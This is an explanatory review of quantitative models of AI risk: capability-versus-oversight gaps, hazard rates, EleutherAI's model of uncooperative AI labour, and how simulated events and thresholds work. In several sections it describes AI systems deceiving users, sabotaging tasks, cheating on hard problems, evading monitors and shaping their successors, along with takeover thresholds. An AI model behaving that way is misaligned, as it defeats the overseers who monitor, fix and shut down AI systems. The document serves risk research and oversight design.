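Control here means the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that subtracting one from the other is meaningless until both are in the same units, so a widening gap doesn't by itself show that people are losing control.

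The choice of units can determine whether the gap between AI capability and oversight appears to widen or narrow. In an invented example, the computing used to train the best AI system grows 25-fold over two years, while the number of safety staff doubles. By these measures, the gap widens greatly. Over the same two years, the system's score on a hacking test rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch rises from 40% to 70%. By this second pair of measures, which a modeller could also defend, the gap halves from 20 points to 10.

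Even if capability and oversight are measured on a common scale, the danger doesn't depend only on whether the gap between them is widening, because the safeguards may have started with a large margin or may already be inadequate. A modeller who makes capability grow by 5% a month and oversight by 2% has assumed that oversight falls behind.

### Putting capability and oversight on one scale

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gets a common scale from games. The subject is scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Engels gives the overseer and the system it oversees Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, if the system leads by D points,

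probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Engels estimated how performance rises with general ability in four oversight games, including Debate and Backdoor Code. A player's score is flat while it is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. An overseer that scores 100 points below its opponent wins 36% of the time, and one that scores 400 points below wins only 9%. The same gap in general ability can therefore matter a great deal in one kind of oversight and hardly at all in another. To use these curves in a simulation of AI development, a modeller would have to assume that supervising an AI company's research resembles one of the games.

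Oversight can also have its own growth equation, with the same form as the one for software:

growth rate of oversight = (labour spent on oversight)ᵃ ÷ (oversight so far)ᵇ

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example in which developers move labour from capability research to oversight just fast enough to prevent runaway growth in capability. By the time capability has grown 100-fold, 90% of the labour is working on oversight. But if capability and oversight both start at 1, oversight has grown only about 13-fold, because a is 1 and b is 2 for oversight, which makes improvements quickly become hard to find. Preventing runaway growth is therefore not enough for oversight to keep up. The example judges whether oversight is adequate by its ratio to capability, which the paper acknowledges is a modelling assumption.

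Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures both sides by their effect on danger. More capable AI raises the hazard rate of a catastrophe, and a stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers it:

hazard rate = hazard rate without safety knowledge × e⁻ˢ

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, the most capable system would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so developers need 5.8 halvings. When they use their usual 5% of computing for safety research, one halving takes about eight months. Using all of it shortens this only to 2.9 months, because 20 times the computing produces only 2.7 times the knowledge. Developers therefore need at least 17 months to meet the limit, even if they use all their computing for safety research.

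These figures depend on the productivity of safety research, which a regulator would need to know but nobody has measured. Gan derived a value from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research during the pause would have to be to achieve that reduction. If the true productivity is half as high, no policy can meet the limit within the scenario's 30 months.

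### Two pools of AI labour

In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge never goes out of date. In EleutherAI's governability model, which David Johnston built in 2026, developers have to keep renewing their oversight as AI spreads, and some of the AI systems that could help with oversight work against it.

The model divides AI labour into two pools. The uncooperative pool contains work that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. The model divides labour by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

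Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and let h be the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour. EleutherAI estimates that AI currently speeds up AI development by 20%, so h is 5. As AI labour grows and the human workforce stays the same size, h shrinks towards zero.

New uncooperative labour comes from two sources:

G = L × (1 − u + h) + p × u

The first term is leakage, which occurs at a rate L and comes from both people and cooperative AI systems. The second is self-propagation, which includes both traits carrying over from one generation to the next and uncooperative systems deliberately shaping their successors. If p is 1, uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does.

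Developers block a fraction f of G with the fixes they already have. EleutherAI assumes that 70% of the blocked labour is lost, as when a filter throws away an output, and that the other 30% joins the cooperative pool, as when developers retrain a system to behave. Total production is therefore

F = (1 − u + h) + p × u − 0.7 × f × G

and the uncooperative share of new production is

n = (1 − f) × G ÷ F

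The share in the whole pool moves towards the share in new production:

change in u = 1.75 × (n − u)

The factor of 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. It affects how fast u reaches its final level, but not what that level is.

### What developers see and what they fix

The fraction f depends on three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour:

- D, the problems that developers have documented but not fixed
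- X, the problems that they have fixed
- E, everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight, from new kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for to deliberate evasion

They determine two fractions:

observed fraction O = (D + X) ÷ (D + X + E)

fixed fraction f = X ÷ (D + X + E)

At the start of the central run, D is 0.44, X is 0.56 and E is 1. Developers therefore observe 50% of misbehaviour but have fixes for only 28%. Only fixes reduce the uncooperative pool. A company with excellent monitors but many unfixed problems has a high O and a low f.

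The stocks change as follows, where ρ is the rate at which developers fix documented problems:

change in D = new findings − ρ × D − D

change in X = ρ × D − X

change in E = new obstacles to detection − E

The last term in each equation is dilution. If a company has enough monitors for 100 AI agents and then runs 200, coverage per agent halves. People and cooperative AI systems produce new findings. New obstacles come partly from automation, since an AI system that completes small, well-defined tasks is much easier to check than one that runs a research programme. The rest come from uncooperative systems working on evasion. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of their labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring.

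A larger pool of uncooperative AI produces more evasion, so developers observe and can fix a smaller fraction of the pool. This lets the pool grow further, creating a reinforcing loop. A larger pool also leaves less cooperative labour to build monitors.

### Why the clock counts AI labour

EleutherAI measures time in the equations by growth in AI labour, rather than in months or years, to avoid having to predict how fast AI will improve. One unit of time passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, which is 1.44 doublings.

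Let v be the speed at which labour reproduces itself. For each unit of existing AI labour, the uncooperative pool gains v × (1 − f) × G in a month, and the two pools together gain v × F. Dividing the first by the second gives n, and v cancels. If AI development goes twice as fast, companies also produce uncooperative systems, cooperative systems and monitors twice as fast, so a fast takeoff and a slow one go through the same sequence of shares at different speeds.

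Takeoff speed doesn't cancel out for anything that runs on calendar time, such as a law that takes two years to pass. The fix rate could also run on calendar time. EleutherAI estimated that a known kind of misbehaviour takes about four months to become half as common, and that AI labour doubles every five months, which gives a ρ of about 1.27. If AI labour doubled every three months and halving the misbehaviour still took four, ρ would be 0.75 and, with everything else at its central value, the uncooperative share would climb towards 100%. So takeoff speed cancels out only if developers fix problems faster when AI development speeds up. That is plausible if AI writes the fixes, but much less so if people have to approve them.

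### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% of AI labour | OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of production traffic, depending on the system; Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated tasks |
| Observed fraction (O) | 50% | monitors in experiments catch 30% to 90% of hidden side tasks |
| True uncooperative share (u) | 5% | 2.5% ÷ 50% |
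| Fix rate (ρ) | 1.27 | falling misbehaviour scores across five of Anthropic's reports on its models |
| Leakage (L) | 0.062 | the rate that roughly keeps today's share stable |
| Self-propagation (p) | 1 | a starting assumption of equal effectiveness |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | judgement |

Only the first and fourth rows rest on measurements of AI misbehaviour over time or in use, and those measurements also have problems. The rate of sabotage in Google DeepMind's tests fell to a fraction of a percent when the scenarios became more realistic. But AI systems cheat more on difficult problems, and AI research probably involves more of those than ordinary use does. EleutherAI made no adjustment in either direction.

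The true share is much less certain than the observed rate. An observed rate of 2.5% implies a true share of 2.8% if monitors catch 90% of misbehaviour, but 8.3% if they catch only 30%. The estimate of leakage is also uncertain, because EleutherAI calculated it by assuming that the true share is 5% and that leakage and fixes are currently in balance. EleutherAI also assumed that AI systems will leak at the same rate as people, although AI does little of the work today.

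The boldest assumption is that all misbehaviour spreads. A system that lies to a user about having run a test counts fully towards the 5%, even if the lie doesn't affect any later system. EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today doesn't spread effectively, but expects that to change. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative pool ends up as about 1.5% of AI labour, far below the level that would cause concern.

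### The central path

With the central values, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%, well past EleutherAI's 10% threshold for high risk. Putting the numbers into the equations shows why. The middle column removes human labour and leaves everything else as it is today.

| | Today | Today without human labour | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour per unit of AI labour | 5 | 0 | 0 |
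| Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| New uncooperative labour from leakage | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| New uncooperative labour from self-propagation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fraction that developers fix | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative share of new production | 5% | 8% | 25% |

People currently do most of the work, and 6% of what they produce leaks. They have no self-reproducing uncooperative pool of their own. When AI takes over the work, leakage shrinks in proportion but self-propagation doesn't, so self-propagation makes up a larger part of a smaller total. The uncooperative share of new production rises from 5% to 8%, and the pool starts to grow.

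If developers kept fixing 28% of misbehaviour, the share would settle at about 16%. It reaches 25% because evasion reduces how much misbehaviour they can see and fix. Without self-propagation, the share would stay near 5%, so leakage alone can't produce a high-risk outcome at the central estimate.

These changes are gradual, even when AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI does ten times as much work as people, and reaches 20% more than five years after AI labour overtakes human labour. These dates assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

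The 25% plateau is fragile, since raising p from 1 to 1.04 removes it and the uncooperative share then grows until it makes up the whole pool. Johnston designed the equations for a world where cooperative labour is a large majority, and considers them less informative once the uncooperative share is above 10%. The central path is therefore better evidence that current oversight could fail under these assumptions than that a quarter of AI labour would end up uncooperative.

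### What would keep the share below 10%

EleutherAI changed one parameter at a time to see what would keep the long-run share under the line:

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI labour | about half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | p below 0.7 |
| More monitoring | about three times as much |
| Faster fixes | about six times as fast |

The first two would mostly be good luck. For example, leakage might be lower because AI turns out to make fewer mistakes than people when building AI. Developers can influence the other two directly, although monitoring could also turn out to be easier than EleutherAI thinks, which would have the same effect as more effort.

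Tripling monitoring works because it raises the observed fraction to about 70% in the long run, which leaves more problems available to fix. Speeding up fixes has a lower limit. In the long run,

f = O × ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)

At the central fix rate, developers have fixed 56% of the problems they have observed. Fixing problems six times as fast raises that to 88%. Even with instant fixes, the uncooperative share would be about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't observed.

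Changes that affect only people make no difference in the long run, because the model assumes that human labour stays fixed while AI labour grows without limit. If human developers leaked less, or if the initial uncooperative share were lower, the path would start lower but end in the same place. The model includes no way for good early decisions to change leakage permanently, so this result doesn't mean that careful human work today is pointless.

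EleutherAI concludes that investment in safety should be roughly three times as high, assuming that three times the spending produces three times the monitoring. In the same analysis, EleutherAI also considers the possibility that research output grows with the square root of spending, in which case tripling monitoring would take nine times the investment. Returns diminish even faster under Gan's assumptions. A company that uses 5% of its computing for safety would need 25 times as much to triple its rate of learning, which is more than all the computing it has. The two models measure different things, and Gan's exponent is only illustrative, but the additional resources needed for safety depend on diminishing returns as much as on anything in the table.

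The required effort also grows quickly with leakage. To represent *AI 2027*, EleutherAI set leakage to 0.9, meaning almost all the effort to build cooperative AI produces uncooperative AI instead. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% then requires a 30-fold improvement in both monitoring and the fix rate.

### What the EleutherAI model leaves out

The biggest omission in EleutherAI's simulation is that nobody responds to what happens. The shares of effort that go to monitoring and fixing are set at the start of each run and do not change. On the central path, the misbehaviour that developers can observe rises from 2.5% of AI labour to about 8%, but no company moves staff to safety or delays a release, and no government intervenes. EleutherAI therefore describes its results as conditional on policy staying the same. A simulation that includes a government has to specify what the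 government would notice and how it would react. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) does this with a simulated regulator.

Including a response would probably make the central path safer, since there would be a clear signal to respond to. Other omissions make the model look too safe. Uncooperative systems can hide and reproduce, but they can't sabotage cooperative work or take it over. The model also holds p constant and assumes that all uncooperative labour propagates equally well. In reality, the traits that spread best would come to dominate the pool, so p would rise over time.

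The model also leaves out false alarms, since every fix falls on uncooperative labour and never on cooperative labour that a monitor has wrongly flagged. Real monitors do produce false alarms, so a company that tripled its monitoring would lose some useful work. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much oversight is enough, but not when more oversight would do more harm than good. It also omits methods that limit the damage an AI system can do even when its misbehaviour goes undetected, such as restricting which tools it can use.

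### Measuring the capacity of governments

In both Gan's model and EleutherAI's, oversight means safety research, monitors and fixes inside AI companies. A simulation with several countries would also need a numerical measure of each government's capability, and researchers who study real states already have some. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the United Nations E-Government Development Index, which covers education and skills, the telecommunications network, and the number and sophistication of online public services. Niu also tried an index of governments' readiness for AI from the consultancy Oxford Insights, but it covers fewer years.

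Niu compared these measures with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. A country was less likely to have any recorded incident in a year after its online services had improved. A rise of 0.1 in the online services score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. Once a country had an incident, however, better online services did not predict how many it had.

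The evidence is weak. With only ten countries, the main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An estimate from a different method passes it, but uses only the six countries whose records changed between years with incidents and years without. More importantly, the result could mean either that capable governments prevent failures or that they handle complaints so smoothly that failures never reach the press. Niu's data can't distinguish these explanations, and two cases Niu cites make the second hard to dismiss. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and in the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. Both governments scored very highly on the UN index while the harm built up largely out of public view.

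A modeller who used such an index to set the share of dangerous AI behaviour that a government catches would be assuming the first explanation is right. The index would be a doubtful choice anyway, because running a good tax website and inspecting an AI company require different skills. Oversight of AI probably depends more on things the index doesn't include, such as legal powers to inspect companies and staff who understand the technology.

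EleutherAI's 2.5% is ambiguous in the same way as Niu's data. It could come from a small amount of misbehaviour that monitors mostly catch or a larger amount that they mostly miss. AI developers can keep old systems and retest them with better tools to find misbehaviour that earlier tests missed. The closest equivalent for governments is a public inquiry, such as the Royal Commission into Robodebt, but inquiries are rare and usually begin only after a scandal. Estimates of how much a government misses will therefore be much rougher than those for an AI company that keeps its old models.

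## How do they turn a simulated state into a measure of risk?

Suppose a simulation reaches a month in which AI does half of the research and monitors catch half of the misbehaviour. To turn that state into a measure of risk, the modeller needs another formula. Some modellers combine the state variables into a score, some calculate the chance of a catastrophe in each month and add up the results, and some only classify states as safe or unsafe. Each method can produce a percentage, but what the percentage means depends on the method.

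### A score on an S-shaped curve

Gomez, in *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control to AI*, built a small model in four weeks for a 2024 course on AI alignment. It calculates two scores. D measures an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and R measures the protections that should stop it from doing harm. Each item in a score has a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance to loss of control, so the ability to spread copies of itself counts for more than persuasion. The difference between the scores then goes through an S-shaped curve:

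risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (D − R − T)))

The risk is 50% when D exceeds R by the threshold T. The parameter k sets how steeply the risk rises around that point.

Gomez gave each capability and protection a range and drew 10,000 sets of values from those ranges. The ranges for capabilities came from Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 1.0 models, and Gomez chose the ranges for protections. For the AI models of the time, the median risk was 1 in 60 million. With higher capabilities and the same protections, it rose to 14.5%.

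More capability was bound to mean more risk, because the formula says so. How much more depends on k, which Gomez fixed in advance. Far below the threshold, halving k has the effect of taking the square root of the risk:

| | AI models of 2024 | Raised capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| k halved | 1 in 7,800 | 29% |
| Gomez's k | 1 in 60 million | 14.5% |
| k doubled | 1 in 3.7 quadrillion | 2.8% |

The AI systems and their protections are the same in every row. In the original run for the 2024 models, the highest of the 10,000 draws was only about 80 times the lowest. Halving k multiplies the median by almost 8,000, so the choice of k affects the result far more than all the uncertainty the simulation sampled.

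Gomez compared the results with the maximum accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and found that AI was currently safer. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* gives the US nuclear regulator's limit for damage to a reactor core as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With Gomez's value of k, the AI models of 2024 look about 6,000 times safer than that, but halving k makes them look slightly more dangerous. The comparison is also doubtful because Gomez's figure is a risk per AI model released, not per year.

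### A hazard that adds up over time

A hazard rate does have a period attached. If H is the total of the monthly hazard rates over a run, then

probability of at least one catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of 11%. The gap between H and the probability widens as H rises. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to an H of 1.39, or a constant hazard of about 7.7% a month. Halving that hazard reduces the probability to 50%, not 37.5%.

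Small monthly hazards add up quickly. In the toy model, the monthly chance of an accident rises from 0.9% to 6% over 30 months. These monthly hazards sum to about 0.82, so more than half of the runs have had their first accident by then. A program can draw the date of each accident from the hazard rate, but a modeller who only wants the probability of an accident can calculate it from the summed hazard.

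Gan uses this method in several papers from November 2026. They simulate the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the hazard without safety knowledge into two parts:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e⁻ˢ

State hazard is the danger of having an AI system of a given capability in use for a month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. Speed is the capability gained per month, and S is again the stock of safety knowledge.

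If a company covers the same stretch of capability at half the speed, it spends twice as many months exposed to state hazard. Step hazard per month halves but lasts twice as long, so its total stays the same. Going slower would therefore make a catastrophe more likely, unless safety researchers learned enough in the extra time to offset the added state hazard.

In Gan's main scenario, starting from full speed, slowing research enough to add one month removes about 0.11 from H through extra knowledge and adds about 0.03 through extra exposure. The net effect is to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Larger slowdowns have much larger effects:

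| Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 50% (full speed) | 18 months | 75% |
| 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, the company finishes in under six years even though almost no computing goes into capability research. This is possible because its stock of computing doubles every six months and research output rises with the square root of the computing used.

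### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. To illustrate its proposed cap on each company's risk, the Project supposed that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap could reduce this chance to around 40%. It gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe.

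Gan describes them as judgements that serve as illustrative inputs, and fits the model to them in four steps:

1. Set the total hazard at full speed to 1.39, so that the probability is 75%.
2. Put three-quarters of that hazard in the second half of the capability scale.
3. Split the hazard equally between state and step.
4. Derive the productivity of safety research from the 40%, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

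The second and third steps are Gan's own assumptions. The second has a large effect on timing, because capability accelerates and the second half of the scale takes only about three months at full speed. The hazard therefore averages about 2% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month for the last three. A constant hazard of 7.7% a month also gives 75% by the end, but more of the risk comes early. The probability of a catastrophe by month 15 is 69% with the constant hazard and 29% with Gan's. A government that stopped development at that point would therefore avoid most of the danger in Gan's version, but little of it if the hazard were constant.

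The fourth step determines how much a slowdown helps. If safety research were twice as productive and everything else stayed the same, the probability at full speed would fall from 75% to 32%. If it were a quarter less productive, the probability would rise to 86%. Gan treats 75% as the top of a plausible range and repeats the main calculations with 25%.

The hazard formula can also be used to check a policy target. The AI Futures Project calculates that a 40% risk shared among three companies means roughly 1% a month for each. This is correct over 18 months. But if the companies slow down and the period lasts 30 months, three companies at 1% a month produce a total hazard of 0.9 and a probability of 59%. A cap on monthly risk limits the total risk only if something also limits the number of months.

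A modeller also has to decide when to stop counting risk. Gan's calculations end when AI reaches the level of top experts, which assumes that the danger ends there, for example because such an AI helps to make its successors safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. In one simulation, two countries, one six months behind the other, both pause for 24 months while continuing their safety research. If the count stops when the first country reaches the final level, the probability of catastrophe is 7%. If it continues until the second country also reaches that level, the probability is 79%. The lower figure assumes that the first country can end the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by intervening against the other's, but the simulation does not show how it would do so.

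### A line between safe and unsafe

A modeller can set a threshold and count the runs that cross it, instead of assigning a probability to each state. EleutherAI, for example, calls a run bad if uncooperative AI reaches 10% of AI labour. This method requires fewer assumptions than a hazard rate, but the resulting percentage is only the share of runs that cross the threshold, and it can change a great deal when the threshold changes.

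In Gomez's run with raised capabilities, the middle half of the draws gave a risk between 9% and 23%. Three-quarters of the draws are therefore unsafe if the threshold is 9%, but only a quarter are if it is 23%. Setting the threshold on the difference between D and R, instead of on the calculated risk, at least stops k from affecting which draws count as unsafe, because a steeper curve changes the risk figures but not the order of the draws.

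To convert the share of bad runs into a probability of catastrophe, we also need the probability of catastrophe in bad runs and in the rest. Suppose 40% of runs cross the line, and a catastrophe follows in 30% of those and in 2% of the rest. The overall probability is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 13%. With a stricter line, more runs would count as bad, but they would be less dangerous on average, so the overall probability should stay at 13%. If a report gives only the share of bad runs, readers have to guess the other two numbers.

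Because a run might cross the threshold briefly and recover, the modeler also has to decide whether the state must stay below it throughout or only end there. Gan's limit on monthly hazard applies in every month, so a later pause can't make up for an earlier breach. A limit on the average over the whole run would be more lenient. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above the 1% average.

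Even a threshold that marks the catastrophe itself can be set at different points. The AI Futures Project considers a late one, more than a billion deaths, and two early ones: a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or the US government can no longer shut down AI companies. The project prefers the early thresholds because governments may have lost the power to intervene long before a late one is crossed, but it finds them vague and harder to agree on. An early threshold is also easier to simulate, because the program needs to represent only who controls the computers, not everything that might happen afterwards. The estimated probability of catastrophe is higher with an early threshold, since some runs that cross it would never have led to mass deaths.

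### How large the losses are

A probability of catastrophe treats all catastrophes as equally bad. That is reasonable for an irreversible loss of control, but a simulation may also include cyberattacks or accidents whose damage ranges from trivial to enormous. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a standard model from insurance for such cases. Events arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and

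expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

The average is hard to estimate if a few very large events cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 accidents in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other one costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million. A sample of 100 accidents has about a 90% chance of containing only small ones, in which case the estimated average would be $1 million. If the sample includes one large accident, the estimate would be about $101 million. Both estimates are far from the true average, and one more large accident could raise the first to roughly the level of the second.

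More data improves the estimated average only slowly, because its variance is σ² ÷ N, where σ² is the variance of a single loss and N is the number of events. In the example, it would take roughly 80,000 accidents to reduce the typical error to 10% of the true average. Simulations have the same problem, since a few hundred runs may include no very large loss, or one that dominates the result.

For some patterns of loss, no amount of data is enough to estimate the average loss. Suppose that doubling the size of a loss always halves the chance of a loss at least that large. Losses between $1 million and $2 million then contribute as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $2 billion, and the average grows without limit as larger losses are included. Real losses are limited because humanity has only so much to lose, but the average then depends on where the modeller sets that limit.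 Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average is finite, and their variance formula is useful only if the variance is finite too, but for AI both assumptions concern events that nobody has observed.

Past losses are also a poor guide because people tend to assume that the worst event so far is about as bad as things can get, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of disasters that haven't happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

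An analyst who considers only past events leaves out the expected losses from imagined ones. Including them should improve the estimate, though the underwriters have no real losses to check their figures against. Even then, the estimate covers only disasters that somebody has thought of. A simulation has the same limit, because its risk index leaves out any kind of disaster the modeller didn't include.

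### Probabilities and rankings

A risk index can be read as a probability if it refers to a definite event in a definite period and its scale is tied to either observed frequencies or somebody's stated beliefs. Nobody has observed frequencies for the loss of control of AI, so for now the scale has to come from beliefs. Gan's 47% is a probability in this sense. Anyone who accepts the 75%, the 40% and the equations should also accept that slowing development to 30 months in that way leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, but there is no reason to believe that figure without accepting the 75%.

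Gomez's figures aren't probabilities, because k and T weren't based on data or on a stated belief about the overall risk. A modeller could convert them fairly easily. If a group of experts estimated the risk for two of the simulated states, the modeller could solve for k and T and use the resulting curve to extend the experts' beliefs to other states. Until then, the index can only rank states from less to more dangerous.

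Even the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose one AI system scores 0.8 on persuasion and 0.2 on copying itself, and another scores 0.3 and 0.6. If persuasion has a weight of 0.3 and copying a weight of 1, the second system ranks as more dangerous, by 0.69 to 0.44. If both weights are 1, the first system ranks higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. A weighted sum also lets a strong protection make up for a missing one, even if the missing one was the only defence against a particular threat. Gomez acknowledges that the model leaves out such links between specific capabilities and protections, and suggests improving it with a network of linked probabilities.

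If an ensemble produces a different probability in each run, the modeller has to combine them. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that averages mislead when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives high estimates much less influence than an ordinary average does. A commenter on the paper noted that the same results included a 7.6% chance that the true risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability. Someone deciding what odds to accept should therefore use the ordinary average, which must exceed 1.6%. The geometric mean and the median better describe a typical run, but most of the danger may come from atypical runs.

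An overall risk estimate can be worth calculating even if nobody trusts it, because it can show which events contribute most to the risk. WASH-1400, a study of the safety of American nuclear reactors, produced accident probabilities that other experts disputed. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, it also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with seemingly minor events.

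## How are events triggered, and what do they change?

An event changes the state of the simulation and often the way the run develops afterwards, unlike a risk index, which only describes how dangerous a state is. After a serious accident, a company may lose its customers, a government may pass a law, and capability may grow more slowly for years. The modeller has to decide what triggers each event and what it changes.

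### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a date. A law set to take effect in month 24 does so in every run, whether or not there has been a disaster by then. Dates suit events that are already scheduled, such as the next stage of a law that a parliament has passed. They work poorly for a treaty that governments would sign only if frightened, because nothing that happens in the run can bring the signing forward.

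A threshold trigger makes an event happen when a state variable crosses a set value. In Davidson's model, investors start increasing their spending faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, so this happens earlier in runs where AI improves faster. The modeller has to pick a variable that the simulated actor could observe. A real government could act after the third reported accident, but not at the moment developers start missing 70% of misbehaviour, because nobody can see that figure directly. The modeller also has to decide whether the event reverses if the variable falls back below the threshold.

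To make an event arrive at random, a model needs a hazard rate. With a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the average wait is ten years, but the event happens within the first year in about 10% of runs and still hasn't happened after ten years in 37%. A program can check for the event at every step, as the toy model does each month, or draw the waiting time at once. For a constant hazard h and a random number u between 0 and 1, the waiting time is −ln(u) ÷ h. If u is 0.5 and h is 0.1, the event happens after 6.9 years.

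A table of transition probabilities divides the possible situations into a few named states and lists the chance of staying in each state or moving to another in one step. In an invented example, the row for "AI boom" might give a 70% chance that the boom continues next year, a 20% chance that regulators bring it under control and a 10% chance that it collapses. Each year, the program looks up the row for the current state and draws a random number to select the next one. This is convenient when the modeller can describe the phases of a process but not the mechanism that leads from one to the next.

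Models often chain triggers. An accident might occur at random, a government might pass a law after the third accident, and the law might take effect a year later.

### A stock, a growth rate or the rules

Some events change a stock once without changing anything else. If thieves copy a company's best model, the thieves' capability jumps that day, but they get no better at research. Other events change a growth rate, as when export controls slow the supply of chips. This difference matters more in longer runs. Suppose capability grows by 5% a month. An event that destroys a fifth of it sets developers back by less than five months. An event that cuts growth to 4% a month takes almost two years to do as much damage, but after ten years it has left capability 68% lower than it would have been.

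An event can also change the rules, such as which equations apply or what the agents are allowed to do. A law might bar companies from releasing a model until an outside auditor approves it, or make them pay for the harm their systems cause. This takes more work to simulate, because the modeller has to write the equations for the new situation in advance. Whether an event changes a rule or only a number also depends on how the model represents companies. A ban on training new systems sets the growth rate to zero in a model where capability grows at a fixed rate. If companies instead choose how fast to go, the ban removes some of their options, and they may look for ways around it.

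*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can. The winner takes nearly everything. In this model, a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is, has a decisive effect only if it leads governments to change the rules that set the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. If it only makes the players expect more damage from a catastrophe, they have nearly as much reason to hurry as before, because the loser still gets almost nothing. A player that trusts its own AI more than its rival's may even speed up, since the rival's victory now looks worse. This result depends on second place being worth almost nothing. If it were worth more, fear alone might slow the players down.

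### A worked example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. It measures capability and governance on the same scale and tracks the gap between them.

- The gap starts at zero and widens by 0.5 units a year.
- The hazard rate of a serious incident, per year, is 0.2 times the gap.
- The first incident brings a law that stops the gap widening.
- A gap of 3 counts as loss of control.

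The gap after t years is 0.5 × t, so the hazard rate is 0.1 × t. The total hazard from the start to year t is t² ÷ 20, which gives

probability of no incident by year t = e^(−t²/20)

To draw the date of the first incident, the program sets this probability equal to a random number u and solves for t:

t = √(−20 × ln u)

If u is 0.5, the incident happens after 3.7 years. The law then holds the gap at 1.9, and the run never reaches loss of control. If u is 0.1, the incident happens after 6.8 years. The gap reaches 3 at year 6, so the law comes about nine months too late.

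A run crosses the line if it has no incident in the first six years, and the probability of that is e^(−36/20), or about 17%. The example is simple enough to solve exactly, but a program that drew 10,000 values of u would get nearly the same answer.

In this model, a run avoids loss of control because an incident occurs, so anything that prevented incidents without narrowing the gap would make loss of control more common. Serious incidents remain likely even in the runs that avoid loss of control. In the run with u = 0.5, the gap stays at 1.9 and the hazard at 0.37 a year, which means another serious incident every 2.7 years on average.

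Most of the good news comes from the assumption about what the law does. The trigger is the same in every row of this table:

| Effect of the first incident | Runs that lose control within ten years |
|---|---|
| The gap stops widening | 17% |
| The gap widens half as fast | 82% |
| The gap shrinks once, by up to 1 unit | 100% |

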